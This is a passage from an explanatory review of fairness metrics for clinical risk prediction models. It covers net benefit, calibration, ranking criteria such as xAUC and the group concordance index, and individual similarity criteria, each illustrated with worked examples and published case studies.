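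Beigang argues that the modified criteria no longer conflict, but the impossibility theorems still hold for the original ones. A flagged patient in the full group B still has a 47% chance of being ill, against 67% in group A, and these are the probabilities that patients and doctors face. The matched comparison also leaves out 400 of the 2,000 patients, and its result depends on which characteristics count as relevant, as with conditional parity.

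*Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) argues that in some realistic circumstances, any model that satisfies counterfactual fairness violates both equalized odds and predictive parity.

### Clinical benefit

A hospital that can't equalize every harm needs some way to weigh one against another. Net benefit does this by using the threshold as an exchange rate. If the clinic offers a place at a risk of 20%, it accepts up to four healthy patients for each ill one, so a false positive costs a quarter as much as a true positive brings (0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25):

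Net benefit = (true positives − 0.25 × false positives) / number of patients

Group A: (160 − 0.25 × 80) / 1,000 = 0.14

Group B: (80 − 0.25 × 90) / 1,000 = 0.0575

For group A, the model has the same net benefit as finding 14 ill patients in every 100 with no false positives. It also does better than flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everybody, which has a net benefit of 0 in group A and −0.125 in group B.

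The model's net benefit is more than twice as high in group A as in group B, but that is a poor reason to call the model unfair. Net benefit can't exceed prevalence, so its maximum is 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B. Matos and colleagues point out that net benefit is expected to be lower in a group with lower prevalence.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, see a deeper problem in comparing groups this way. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it does more damage where more people are ill. The usual formula drops a term for prevalence, because that term makes no difference when researchers compare two models on the same patients. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues put it back:

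Subgroup net benefit = (1 − prevalence) + λ × net benefit

The term 1 − prevalence is the share of the group without the disease, its baseline before any model is used. λ describes how well the treatment works, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a full cure). The suggested estimate of λ is the relative risk reduction, the proportion of bad outcomes that the treatment prevents. If λ is 0.5 at the clinic, group A rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and group B from 0.90 to about 0.93. Group A started out worse off and the model narrows the gap from 0.10 to about 0.06, so group A's larger gain now looks like a point in the model's favor.

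Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the metric to models of the five-year risk of type 2 diabetes, which they built from the records of 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large research database. The models would help doctors choose whom to refer to a program on diet and exercise. They set the threshold at 15% and λ at 0.58, the risk reduction found in a diabetes prevention trial. The table shows subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people for a policy of treating nobody and for a model that included ethnicity as a predictor.

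| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | Model with ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the Asian group, which had the most diabetes, gained the most. The gap between the White and Asian groups shrank from 421 to 373, a reduction of 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group and lost 32 of its 55 points there. Separate models for each group did about as well as one model with ethnicity as a predictor.

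Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tested a policy that treats a random 5% of people. It narrowed the White–Asian gap by 25 but harmed both groups, because most of the people it picked didn't need the program. A hospital that looked only at the gap might consider it a modest success.

The method's main weakness is that the size of the gaps depends on the threshold and λ, which someone has to supply. The data are also unbalanced, since 94.3% of participants were White, 2.1% Asian and 1.6% Black.

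In practice, equal errors do not always mean equal benefit. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* examines UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. If the risk reaches 2%, it recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The 2018 version used race as a predictor. The 2022 version replaced race with earlier infections and the duration of the fever, and came significantly closer to equal sensitivity for Black and non-Black children.

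Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, while among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. The researchers estimated that the average outcome, given the later decisions about antibiotics, would hardly change, going from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale where higher is better.

They concluded that more equal predictions had not led to more equal outcomes. I find this only partly convincing. The outcome gap between the groups fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068. The researchers report that this change was not significant (p = 0.44), but the standard deviation they give for it (0.0027) suggests a clearer result. They also valued outcomes by what an insurer or patient might pay, which is a crude measure of a child's discomfort or a missed infection.

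### When the label is wrong

All these criteria treat the recorded outcome as the truth. This was the problem in the 2019 case of the US program for extra care, where the recorded outcome was cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that the program's tool was about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients when they compared its scores with later costs. But among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chakradeo and colleagues report that a revision that no longer relied on cost fixed the disparity.

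A correct label doesn't remove every problem. Chakradeo and colleagues also describe a 2007 calculator that estimated whether a woman could safely give birth vaginally after a cesarean. It predicted lower success for African American and Hispanic women, probably because of differences in income, education and insurance. Doctors who relied on it steered these women toward more surgery. The outcome was real and easy to record, but it reflected social conditions that the score treated as a feature of the patient. The developers removed race and ethnicity in 2021.

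Treatment can also distort the label. Suppose 100 patients each have a score of 40%, doctors treat all of them because of it, and the treatment halves their risk. Only 20 fall ill, so the score looks twice as high as it should be, although it was right for untreated patients. If doctors treat high scores in group A more often than in group B, the model will seem to overestimate risk in A. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) therefore compares scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. That estimate requires its own statistical models, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the data on why doctors treated some patients and not others.

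### Calibration gaps and small groups

Recent studies suggest that calibration can reveal problems that other metrics miss. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that had won a 2020 competition for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. On 10,982 images, its AUROC, a measure of how well scores rank ill patients above healthy ones, was almost the same for women (0.946) and men (0.951). Comparisons by age and sex also found no significant gaps. The model nonetheless failed the calibration test, mostly because it overestimated risk, and patients' age was the main characteristic linked to the errors.

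Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance of this test to zero, so any deviation from perfect calibration counted. With thousands of images, even a trivial deviation could cause a failure. The result shows that a calibration gap exists but not how large it is, which a doctor would also want to know.

Their second dataset had the opposite problem. It included 603 images with information on skin type, from I (the palest) to VI (the darkest), but only 22 were of type IV and none were of types V or VI. The third-placed model found two of the three melanomas in type IV skin, a sensitivity of 67%, and finding the third would have raised this to 100%. Dominique and colleagues compared only skin types I and II, so the study provides almost no evidence about darker skin, where most people would worry about such a model.

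The clinic has a milder version of this problem. With 100 ill patients in group B, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With 10 ill patients, the margin would be about 25 points, and a gap of 20 points between groups could easily be due to chance. Finding "no significant difference" in a small group is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

Small groups also limit what developers can do about performance gaps. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* found that a model that left out race and ethnicity was worse calibrated and missed more recurrences among minority patients than among non-Hispanic White patients. Building a separate model for each group worked no better than adding race and ethnicity as predictors, which the researchers attributed to the small number of patients in some groups.

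Hospitals may not know in advance which groups to check. Neher and Wolfson propose an algorithm, the "unfairness tree", to find them. It repeatedly splits patients by whichever characteristic best separates those whose risk the model overestimates from those whose risk it underestimates, and stops when no characteristic makes a significant difference. They applied it to six models that predicted deaths in a large trial of heart attack patients. The models' performance consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Repeated splitting can produce tiny groups with unreliable results, so Neher and Wolfson recommend checking whether a pattern remains when the smallest groups are left out.

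Performance gaps can also change after a model goes into use. Matos and colleagues cite a ten-year study of models for surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals. The pneumonia model lost accuracy over time, more so for Black patients than for White patients.

Many developers don't evaluate fairness metrics at all. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and none of them evaluated a fairness metric. Some compared performance between the sexes or races but didn't discuss what a difference would mean for fairness. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from a single group.

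### Which criteria to use

The table sets the clinic's results beside the ratings that Matos and colleagues give these criteria, with λ = 0.5 for subgroup net benefit.

| Criterion | Group A | Group B | Rating | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% | Use with caution | Report with predictive equality |
| Predictive equality | 10% | 10% | Use with caution | Report with equal opportunity |
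| Equalized odds | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Inadvisable | |
| Predictive parity | 66.7% | 47.1% | Use with caution | Report with negative predictive value |
| Calibration within groups | Holds | Holds | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC |
| Subgroup net benefit | 0.87 | 0.93 | Recommended | Clear clinical rationale |

Matos and colleagues object to equalized odds, one of the best-known criteria in the field, because nobody has settled how to combine sensitivity and the false positive rate into one number, and because the combined number is hard to interpret. One common version, the average odds difference, is the mean of the gaps between groups in these two rates. If sensitivity is 85% in group A and 75% in group B, and the false positive rate is 5% in A and 15% in B, the gaps (A minus B) are +10 and −10 points. The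 average is 0, which would indicate perfect fairness, even though the model is worse for group B on both measures.

Matos and colleagues also dislike the name "equalized odds" because the criterion compares rates, not odds. They add that it conflicts with predictive parity when prevalence differs between groups, but this objection applies equally to predictive parity, which they rate more favorably. Their strongest argument is against summarizing equalized odds as a single number. A hospital that reports the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate side by side, as they advise, has all the information it needs to check equalized odds.

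Matos and colleagues are wary of every metric that depends on a threshold, because developers often choose the threshold arbitrarily. They are also cautious about how people measure calibration. Expected calibration error, a common summary, sorts patients into bins by score and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed risk. The result depends on the choice of bins, and it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If a model overestimates risk in group A and underestimates it in group B by the same amount, the two groups have the same error, so Matos and colleagues want a separate calibration plot for each group.

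They advise against comparing overall accuracy, because it counts a missed disease and a false alarm as the same error. They recommend subgroup net benefit, which treats the two differently, but call for more testing because it has rarely been tried beyond the UK Biobank models.

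## Rank criteria: who is placed above whom

The hospital's 20% threshold flags 410 patients. If the clinic has only 190 places, the hospital will probably give them to the patients with the highest risk scores. Whether a patient gets a place then depends on how many others have higher scores, including patients from the other group. Rank criteria test whether a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones equally well for every group.

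### Ranking within each group

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(score of ill patient > score of healthy patient)

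A model that ranks every ill patient above every healthy one has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. AUROC parity requires the AUROC to be the same in every group when calculated from each group's patients alone.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before hospitals use it, measures the gap between groups by subtracting the lowest group's AUROC from the highest. Matos and colleagues describe a study by Byrd and colleagues that used ratios to check a commercial index that predicts which hospital patients will soon deteriorate. Most groups had a ratio above 1.00 to the reference group, but patients of unknown ethnicity had 0.93. Gaps of the same size may have very different consequences for patients, as with a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 and a drop from 0.70 to 0.60.

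Eight patients are enough to show what AUROC parity misses:

| | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.1 |

Within each group, both ill patients score higher than both healthy ones, so AUROC is 1.0 in A and in B, and the two groups have perfect AUROC parity. But if the clinic has three places, they go to the patients with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The patient who scored 0.6 is a healthy member of group A, who gets a place ahead of both ill patients in group B.

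### Ranking across groups

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to detect this problem. It pairs ill patients from one group with healthy patients from the other:

xAUC(A, B) = P(score of ill patient in A > score of healthy patient in B) = 4 of 4 pairs = 1.0

xAUC(B, A) = P(score of ill patient in B > score of healthy patient in A) = 2 of 4 pairs = 0.5

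The criterion is that the two values should be equal, and here they differ by 0.5.

Pairwise ranking fairness compares each group's ill patients with all healthy patients, regardless of group. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally and credits the idea to *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), which compared items that users of recommender systems had clicked with items they had not. For the eight patients, the values are 8 of 8 pairs for group A and 6 of 8 for group B.

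One table holds everything needed for all three criteria:

| | Ranked above healthy in A | Ranked above healthy in B | Ranked above all healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients in A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ill patients in B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

AUROC parity compares the AUROC within group A with the AUROC within group B. The xAUC criterion compares the two cross-group entries, and pairwise ranking fairness compares the entries in the last column. Kallus and Zhou show that the overall AUROC is always a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group values. Here the weights are equal and the average is 0.875, which is high enough to obscure the 0.5.

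A ranking with an xAUC gap of zero can still be poor. Cui and colleagues reorder nine patients in two ways, each of which reduces the gap from 0.75 to 0. One order has an overall AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance, and the other has 0.83. Cui and colleagues also define unsupervised ranking fairness, which requires a random patient from group A to outrank a random patient from group B half the time. It is the ranking equivalent of demographic parity because it doesn't use diagnoses, and it likewise penalizes an accurate model when prevalence differs between the groups.

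Kallus and Zhou found cross-group gaps in real data too. Using records of 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study, they predicted who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. AUROC was 0.768 for both sexes. But men who developed the disease outranked women who didn't in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it outranked men who didn't in 73.7%.

Kallus and Zhou also trained a model on the COMPAS data on reoffending. The developer of the COMPAS tool had cited similar AUROCs for Black and White defendants as a sign of fairness. In Kallus and Zhou's model, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for White defendants (0.701). Yet the model gave Black defendants who did not reoffend a lower risk score than White defendants who did in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% for White defendants who did not reoffend and Black defendants who did.

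### A gap can come from prevalence alone

The clinic's model, with its four possible scores, is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Its rankings, with ties counted as half, still differ:

| | Ranked above healthy in A | Ranked above healthy in B | Ranked above all healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients in A | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Ill patients in B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

AUROC is slightly higher in group B, but the xAUC gap of about 0.06 favors group A. This gap is as large as the one in the Framingham data, even though no score here is too high or too low. The disease is twice as common in A, so patients there tend to have higher scores whether or not they turn out to be ill.

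Closing the gap would mean finding fewer ill patients. With 190 places, the hospital would take the 160 patients in A and 30 in B who score 80%, of whom 152 are ill. If it gave ten of A's places to patients in B who score 40%, it would find about four fewer ill people. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that, when prevalence differs, calling an xAUC gap unfair assumes that randomly drawn patients from each group ought to face the same risk of misranking, however common the disease is in their group. A hospital could reasonably reject that assumption if it trusts its scores. The gap is more worrying if the scores in one group are systematically wrong, which can't be detected from the ranking alone.

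### Why ranking ignores calibration

Rank criteria use only the order of the scores. Halving every patient's score would not change that order, so AUROC, xAUC and pairwise ranking fairness would stay the same. But a patient whose score matched their true risk of 30% would now have a score of 15%, which could fall below a clinic's decision threshold.

Changing only one group's scores affects some rank criteria but not others. Suppose the hospital adds 0.25 to the score of each group B patient among the eight. The ill patients in that group now have scores of 0.75 and 0.65, and the healthy ones 0.55 and 0.35. AUROC within each group is still 1.0, but the cross-group values are now both 1.0 too, and all three places go to ill patients. xAUC can therefore detect that one group's scores are all too low, while AUROC parity can't. Neither shows whether the new scores are correct as probabilities.

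Kallus and Zhou made a similar adjustment on the Framingham data, applying an increasing function to one group's scores. The cross-group values became almost equal (0.761 and 0.758), and the overall AUROC barely changed. They use this to illustrate how much the scores would have to be distorted to equalize xAUC, and they doubt that adjusting risk scores is always appropriate.

### Survival data and the concordance index

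Many medical models predict when an event, such as a stroke or death, will happen. Studies often end before every patient has had the event, and some patients drop out earlier. Statisticians call patients in both groups censored, meaning that researchers know only that the event had not happened by the last contact. Counting them as healthy would be a mistake, because they might have a stroke a month later.

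The concordance index gets around this by using only pairs of patients whose order is certain. If one patient has a stroke in year 2 and another is still stroke-free in year 5, the first patient's stroke clearly came earlier. If the second patient left the study in year 1, the order is unknown and the pair doesn't count. The index is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the earlier event has the higher score:

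Concordance index = P(score of i > score of j | i's event comes before j's)

In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) split the concordance index by group. Their group-conditional concordance index, xCI(A, B), uses only pairs in which the patient with the earlier event belongs to group A and the other patient to group B. When A and B are the same group, xCI is the ordinary concordance index for that group.

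Suppose the hospital follows the eight patients for five years. The four ill patients have a stroke in years 1 to 4, in the order of their scores, and the four healthy ones are still stroke-free at the end. Only pairs of two healthy patients are not comparable, which leaves 22 pairs:

| Earlier stroke in | Other patient in | Comparable pairs | Correctly ordered | xCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
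| B | B | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| A | B | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| B | A | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All | All | 22 | 20 | 0.91 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the overall index is a weighted average of the group values, with each group pair weighted by its share of the comparable pairs. In the example, the worst value has the smallest weight, 4 of 22. A group with later events also gets little weight, because its patients have the earlier event in few comparable pairs. A model can therefore rank these patients badly and still have a good overall index.

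An older metric, concordance imparity, doesn't solve this. Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, compare each patient in a group with every other patient, drop the pairs that can't be ordered, and calculate the share that the model orders correctly. The imparity is the largest difference in this share between any two groups. Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well a model separates risk within each group, but in Zhang and Weiss's procedure the other patient can come from any group, so a pair of patients from different groups counts toward both groups' shares. The two misordered pairs in the example lower the shares for A and B equally, to 0.91, so the imparity is 0.

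Censoring also distorts the count of comparable pairs, because early events are more likely to be recorded than late ones. Wang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to pairs that were less likely to be observed. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B are still in the study after three years, researchers would observe only 40% of the cross-group pairs in which the first event comes at that point, so each observed pair counts 2.5 times. The correction fails if patients' reasons for leaving are related to their risk, for example if the sickest patients in group B tend to drop out. *Competing Risks* (2025) points out another common simplification, treating patients who die of something else as censored, although they can no longer have the event.

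### Two cardiovascular case studies

Wang and colleagues first fitted three common survival models to predict ten-year stroke risk, using combined data on Black and White participants in three long-running US studies (Framingham Offspring, MESA and ARIC). In the tables below, "Black above White" means that the Black patient had the earlier event and the model ranked that patient higher.

| Model | Black above Black | White above White | Black above White | White above Black | Cross-group gap |
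|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 | 0.213 |
| Random survival forest | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.602 | 0.227 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.570 | 0.176 |

The cross-group values suggest that the models were worse for White patients. When a White patient had a stroke earlier than a Black patient, the accelerated failure time model ranked the White patient higher only slightly more often than chance. The within-group values alone would suggest instead that the models were slightly worse for Black patients.

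The second case study tested PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk. They have separate versions for men and women and don't use race. Wang and colleagues applied them to about 20,000 patients from Truveta, a US database of health records.

| Predicted event | Man above man | Woman above woman | Man above woman | Woman above man | Cross-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
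| Any cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 | 0.060 |
| Atherosclerotic disease | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 | 0.092 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 | 0.039 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the equations are more accurate among women, but that women would more often lose out to men if a hospital used the scores to allocate preventive care. They also judge that the cross-group disparity is not substantial.

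The evidence that women are disadvantaged is weak, because the cross-group gap compares women ranked against men with men ranked against women. The disadvantage disappears when both are ranked against the same group. For any cardiovascular disease, women with an earlier event outranked men in 75.5% of pairs, and men with an earlier event outranked other men in 74.5%. Against women, the figures were 82.5% for women and 81.5% for men. Women would therefore be no worse off under pairwise ranking fairness, which uses this same-group comparison. The gap seems to arise because men who stay well longer are harder to tell apart from people who fall ill.

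The stroke result is better supported. In the Cox model, Black patients with an earlier stroke were ranked above their opponents more often than White patients with an earlier stroke, both against White opponents (0.835 and 0.754) and against Black opponents (0.718 and 0.622). This may partly reflect a real difference in risk, as in the clinic's calibrated model. Wang and colleagues did not check calibration in either case study and give no confidence intervals for the figures.

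Wang and colleagues also tested models of mortality in 7,874 Minnesota residents aged 50 or over. A Cox model that included sex ranked 80% of pairs correctly when the man should have ranked above the woman, but only 43% when the woman should have ranked above the man. Without sex, the figures were 64% and 63%. When the researchers altered two blood measurements for every woman so that they revealed sex, the gap in the model without sex rose from 1 to 31 percentage points. This is the weakness of unawareness, since other variables can reveal sex even when the model leaves it out. Even where the gap is small, leaving sex out may be unwise, because men die earlier on average and a model that ignores this could underestimate their risk.

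### A separate family, and a disputed one

Liu and colleagues list rank metrics separately from performance metrics, although AUROC itself measures ranking. Their performance family includes any standard machine learning metric compared between groups as a difference or ratio, so AUROC parity belongs there. They probably separate the two families because a performance metric for group A can be computed from A's patients alone, while xAUC requires patients from both groups.

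The distinction is small, since AUROC and xAUC are the same calculation with a different set of healthy patients. Because of this distinction, Liu and colleagues found only nine papers with rank metrics, mostly on survival in cancer and critical care, although researchers compare rankings more often than that. Matos and colleagues group AUROC parity, xAUC, pairwise ranking fairness and concordance imparity together as metrics of discrimination in the statistical sense.

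Within that category, they recommend AUROC parity if researchers pair it with a calibration metric. They call the cross-group metrics and concordance imparity "inadvisable" for now because these lack a clear motivation, enough detail on implementation or thorough clinical validation. They accept that some could become useful after more research. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, reports AUROC and calibration for each group, but its formal statistical test is for equalized odds.

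Their literature search ended in October 2024, so it could not have found the work by Wang and colleagues, which answers part of the criticism. Wang and colleagues explain why order across groups matters when patients compete for places. They also give a formula for censored data and prove that it converges on the true value. No one has yet shown that a hospital acting on an xCI gap would treat its patients better, or how large a gap should cause concern.

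A calibrated model can rank patients poorly, for example by giving everyone the same score, but it can't rank them backwards. If 40% of patients who score 40% are ill and 10% of those who score 10% are ill, ill patients must tend to have higher scores. Wang and colleagues therefore also overstate the case against calibration when they write that a perfectly calibrated model could have its order totally wrong.

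They limit the new index to waiting lists, referral queues and other settings where a place given to one patient is lost to another. For a cheap preventive service open to everyone eligible, they think calibration, error rates at the threshold and clinical benefit may matter more.

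## Similarity criteria: similar patients, similar predictions

Moving a flag from one patient to an equally ill patient in the same group doesn't change the group's rates. Similarity criteria can detect such a swap because they compare patients in pairs and require similar patients to get similar predictions.

### The similarity condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, stated the condition that most later work builds on:

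D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

On the right, d(x, y) is the distance between two people. It runs from 0 to 1, and a small distance means they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. M(x) stands for the chances the model gives person x, such as a 30% chance of a place at the clinic and a 70% chance of none. D measures how far apart two people's chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest choice of D is the difference between their chances of a yes. The more alike two people are in the ways that matter, the closer their chances must be.

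Later versions often multiply the distance by a constant, L, and compare predictions directly:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

A constant of 1 gives the same limit as the original, and a larger constant allows bigger gaps.

Suppose two of the clinic's patients are at distance 0.1 and have risk scores of 0.18 and 0.22. With a constant of 1, the condition allows their scores to differ by up to 0.1, so the actual difference of 0.04 satisfies it. But the 20% threshold flags only the second patient, and the flags decide who gets a place. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the patients' outcomes differ by 1, ten times what the condition allows.

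*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) also describes a version with fixed tolerances, under which patients within a distance ε of each other must have predictions within δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two patients' scores pass again. This version is easier to check, but the limit on predictions disappears as soon as the distance exceeds ε, so two patients at distance 0.11 could get any scores.

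### Why the decisions are random

The failure at the threshold is unavoidable. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if people vary continuously, a yes-or-no rule can satisfy the condition only by treating everyone the same. In a chain of patients from one the rule refuses to one it accepts, each almost identical to the next, the decision must flip somewhere, so two nearly identical patients get opposite decisions. Raising the constant doesn't help, because the patients on either side of the flip can be arbitrarily similar.

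Dwork and colleagues avoid this by having the model assign chances and then drawing the decision at random. The hospital could raise the chance of a place steadily from 0% at a risk score of 0 to 100% at a score of 0.4. The two patients would then have chances of 45% and 55%, a gap of 0.1, which is the largest the condition allows. But a patient with a 30% risk would have a one in four chance of missing out, and a patient with a 10% risk would have a one in four chance of getting in. Such a lottery is hard to defend when the clinic has room for everyone who needs a place.

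Dwork and colleagues also proved that the condition still holds after any further processing of the outcome that the model has drawn. Their proof does not cover applying a threshold to the risk score, which is how most medical models work.

Many models satisfy the condition, including one that gives everyone the same chances. To choose among them, the organization using the model assigns a loss to each decision about each person, such as a high loss for turning away an ill patient. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then finds the model with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition.

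### No sensitive attribute required

The condition has no term for sex, age or ethnicity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies it to a small sample of job applicants, comparing every pair regardless of gender, and finds pairs that violate it. A hospital that doesn't record ethnicity could do the same with its patients. The condition also protects people who belong to no recognized group, but it guarantees demographic parity only if the groups are close together under the chosen distance.

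"Awareness" in the title means that the distance may use a sensitive attribute. A distance for kidney function, for example, could compare each patient's creatinine with the normal level for their sex, which the MELD score doesn't do. If the distance instead treats patients who differ only in the attribute as identical, the condition becomes a counterfactual criterion, which tests what happens when the attribute changes.

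Two patients are enough to prove a violation, which Ben-David and colleagues see as typical of individual fairness. No pair of patients could prove that sensitivity differs between groups. But the condition doesn't identify which of the two patients was mistreated. This is clear if only one of them gets a place, but if two similar patients have scores of 0.18 and 0.50, either score could be wrong. Ben-David and colleagues therefore want individual criteria to specify who has been mistreated.

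### Consistency scores

With 2,000 patients, the hospital would have to check 1,999,000 pairs. Many studies use a consistency score instead, which Zemel and colleagues introduced. It compares each patient with their nearest neighbors, the k patients at the smallest distance from them:

Consistency = 1 − average of |patient's flag − share of the k neighbors with a flag|

Here is the calculation for four patients and their five nearest neighbors:

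| Patient | Flag | Neighbors with a flag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 5 of 5 = 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes (1) | 3 of 5 = 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | No (0) | 1 of 5 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | No (0) | 0 of 5 = 0 | 0 |

The average difference is 0.15, so consistency is 0.85. A perfect score is 1.

The consistency score is easy to misread when flags are rare. If a model flags a share p of patients at random, its expected score is 1 − 2 × p × (1 − p). Random flags would score about 0.67 at the clinic's overall rate of 20.5%, and 0.96 at a rate of 2%. A consistency score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a random model that flags equally often. The method also finds neighbors for everyone, so a patient with a very unusual condition is compared with people who may not resemble them at all.

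For survival models, researchers compare predictions of when an event will occur. Keya and colleagues added a similarity penalty to the Cox model. Rahman and Purushotham extended the idea to survival models in general by penalizing differences in predicted survival probabilities between similar patients. Gao and colleagues report that penalizing these differences significantly reduced disparities on three health-care datasets, with accuracy close to that of standard models.

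### Choosing the distance

All of these measures depend on how the distance between patients is defined, and health care has no standard definition. Many studies use an off-the-shelf formula such as Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Suppose two patients differ by 10 years in age and by 1 mg/dL in creatinine. Their Euclidean distance is about 10, nearly all from age. If the laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per liter, the same creatinine difference is about 88, and the distance is about 89, nearly all from creatinine. Putting the measurements on a common scale removes the effect of units, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give age relative to creatinine.

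Dwork and colleagues thought that a regulator or a civil rights organization would typically set the distance between people, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also suggested asking a panel of experts how similar pairs of people are, or using machine learning to find a distance in the data. Ilvento later built distances from people's judgments of similarity, and Mukherjee and colleagues learned them from data that included hand-picked groups of similar examples.

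The right distance between patients depends on the decision. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) describes a 1990s algorithm that predicted which pneumonia patients would die within 30 days, so that a hospital could admit those at high risk. The historical data showed fewer deaths among patients with asthma, because people used to breathing problems sought care sooner, so the algorithm gave them a lower risk. But they were more likely to develop complications, and an experienced doctor would have admitted them.

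Suppose one patient has pneumonia and asthma, another has mild pneumonia and no asthma, and both have a 5% risk of death in the data. An insurer estimating deaths could reasonably treat them as alike, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not, because the first patient's low risk depends on prompt care. If the hospital measured the distance between patients by their recorded risk of death, a model that sent both home would satisfy the similarity criterion.

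A biased measurement also biases any distance calculated from it. Pulse oximetry estimates blood oxygen through the skin, and Liu and colleagues mention an algorithm for it that was less accurate for people with darker skin. Suppose two patients both have an oxygen level of 88%, but the device reads 88% for one and 92% for the other. A distance based on the readings puts them 4 points apart and lets a model treat the second patient as healthier. A distance based on past health-care costs, which stood in for need in the 2019 case, would place a Black patient next to a White patient who was less sick.

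### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that similar treatment can't define fairness and that nobody should rely on it alone. It isn't enough for fairness, because a system can treat similar people similarly while rejecting everyone or raising everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. A defender could call these cases unjust rather than unfair, but Fleisher answers that people rejected this way could rightly complain of unfairness. Dwork and colleagues' method would avoid rejecting everyone if the loss for missing ill patients were high, but then the patients would be protected by the loss function rather than the similarity condition.

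Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows that someone could even use the condition as cover for discrimination. One trick is to "fold" the scores. Suppose that patients who score between 0.20 and 0.30 mostly belong to group B. The hospital reverses the order of the scores in this range and shifts all higher scores down by 0.20:

| Original score | Folded score |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.18 |
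| 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |

Folding moves no two scores further apart, so if the original scores satisfied the condition, the folded scores do too. But the patient who originally scored 0.28 now scores lower than the one who had 0.22, and both have fallen below the threshold. Checking calibration or group B's sensitivity would probably reveal this.

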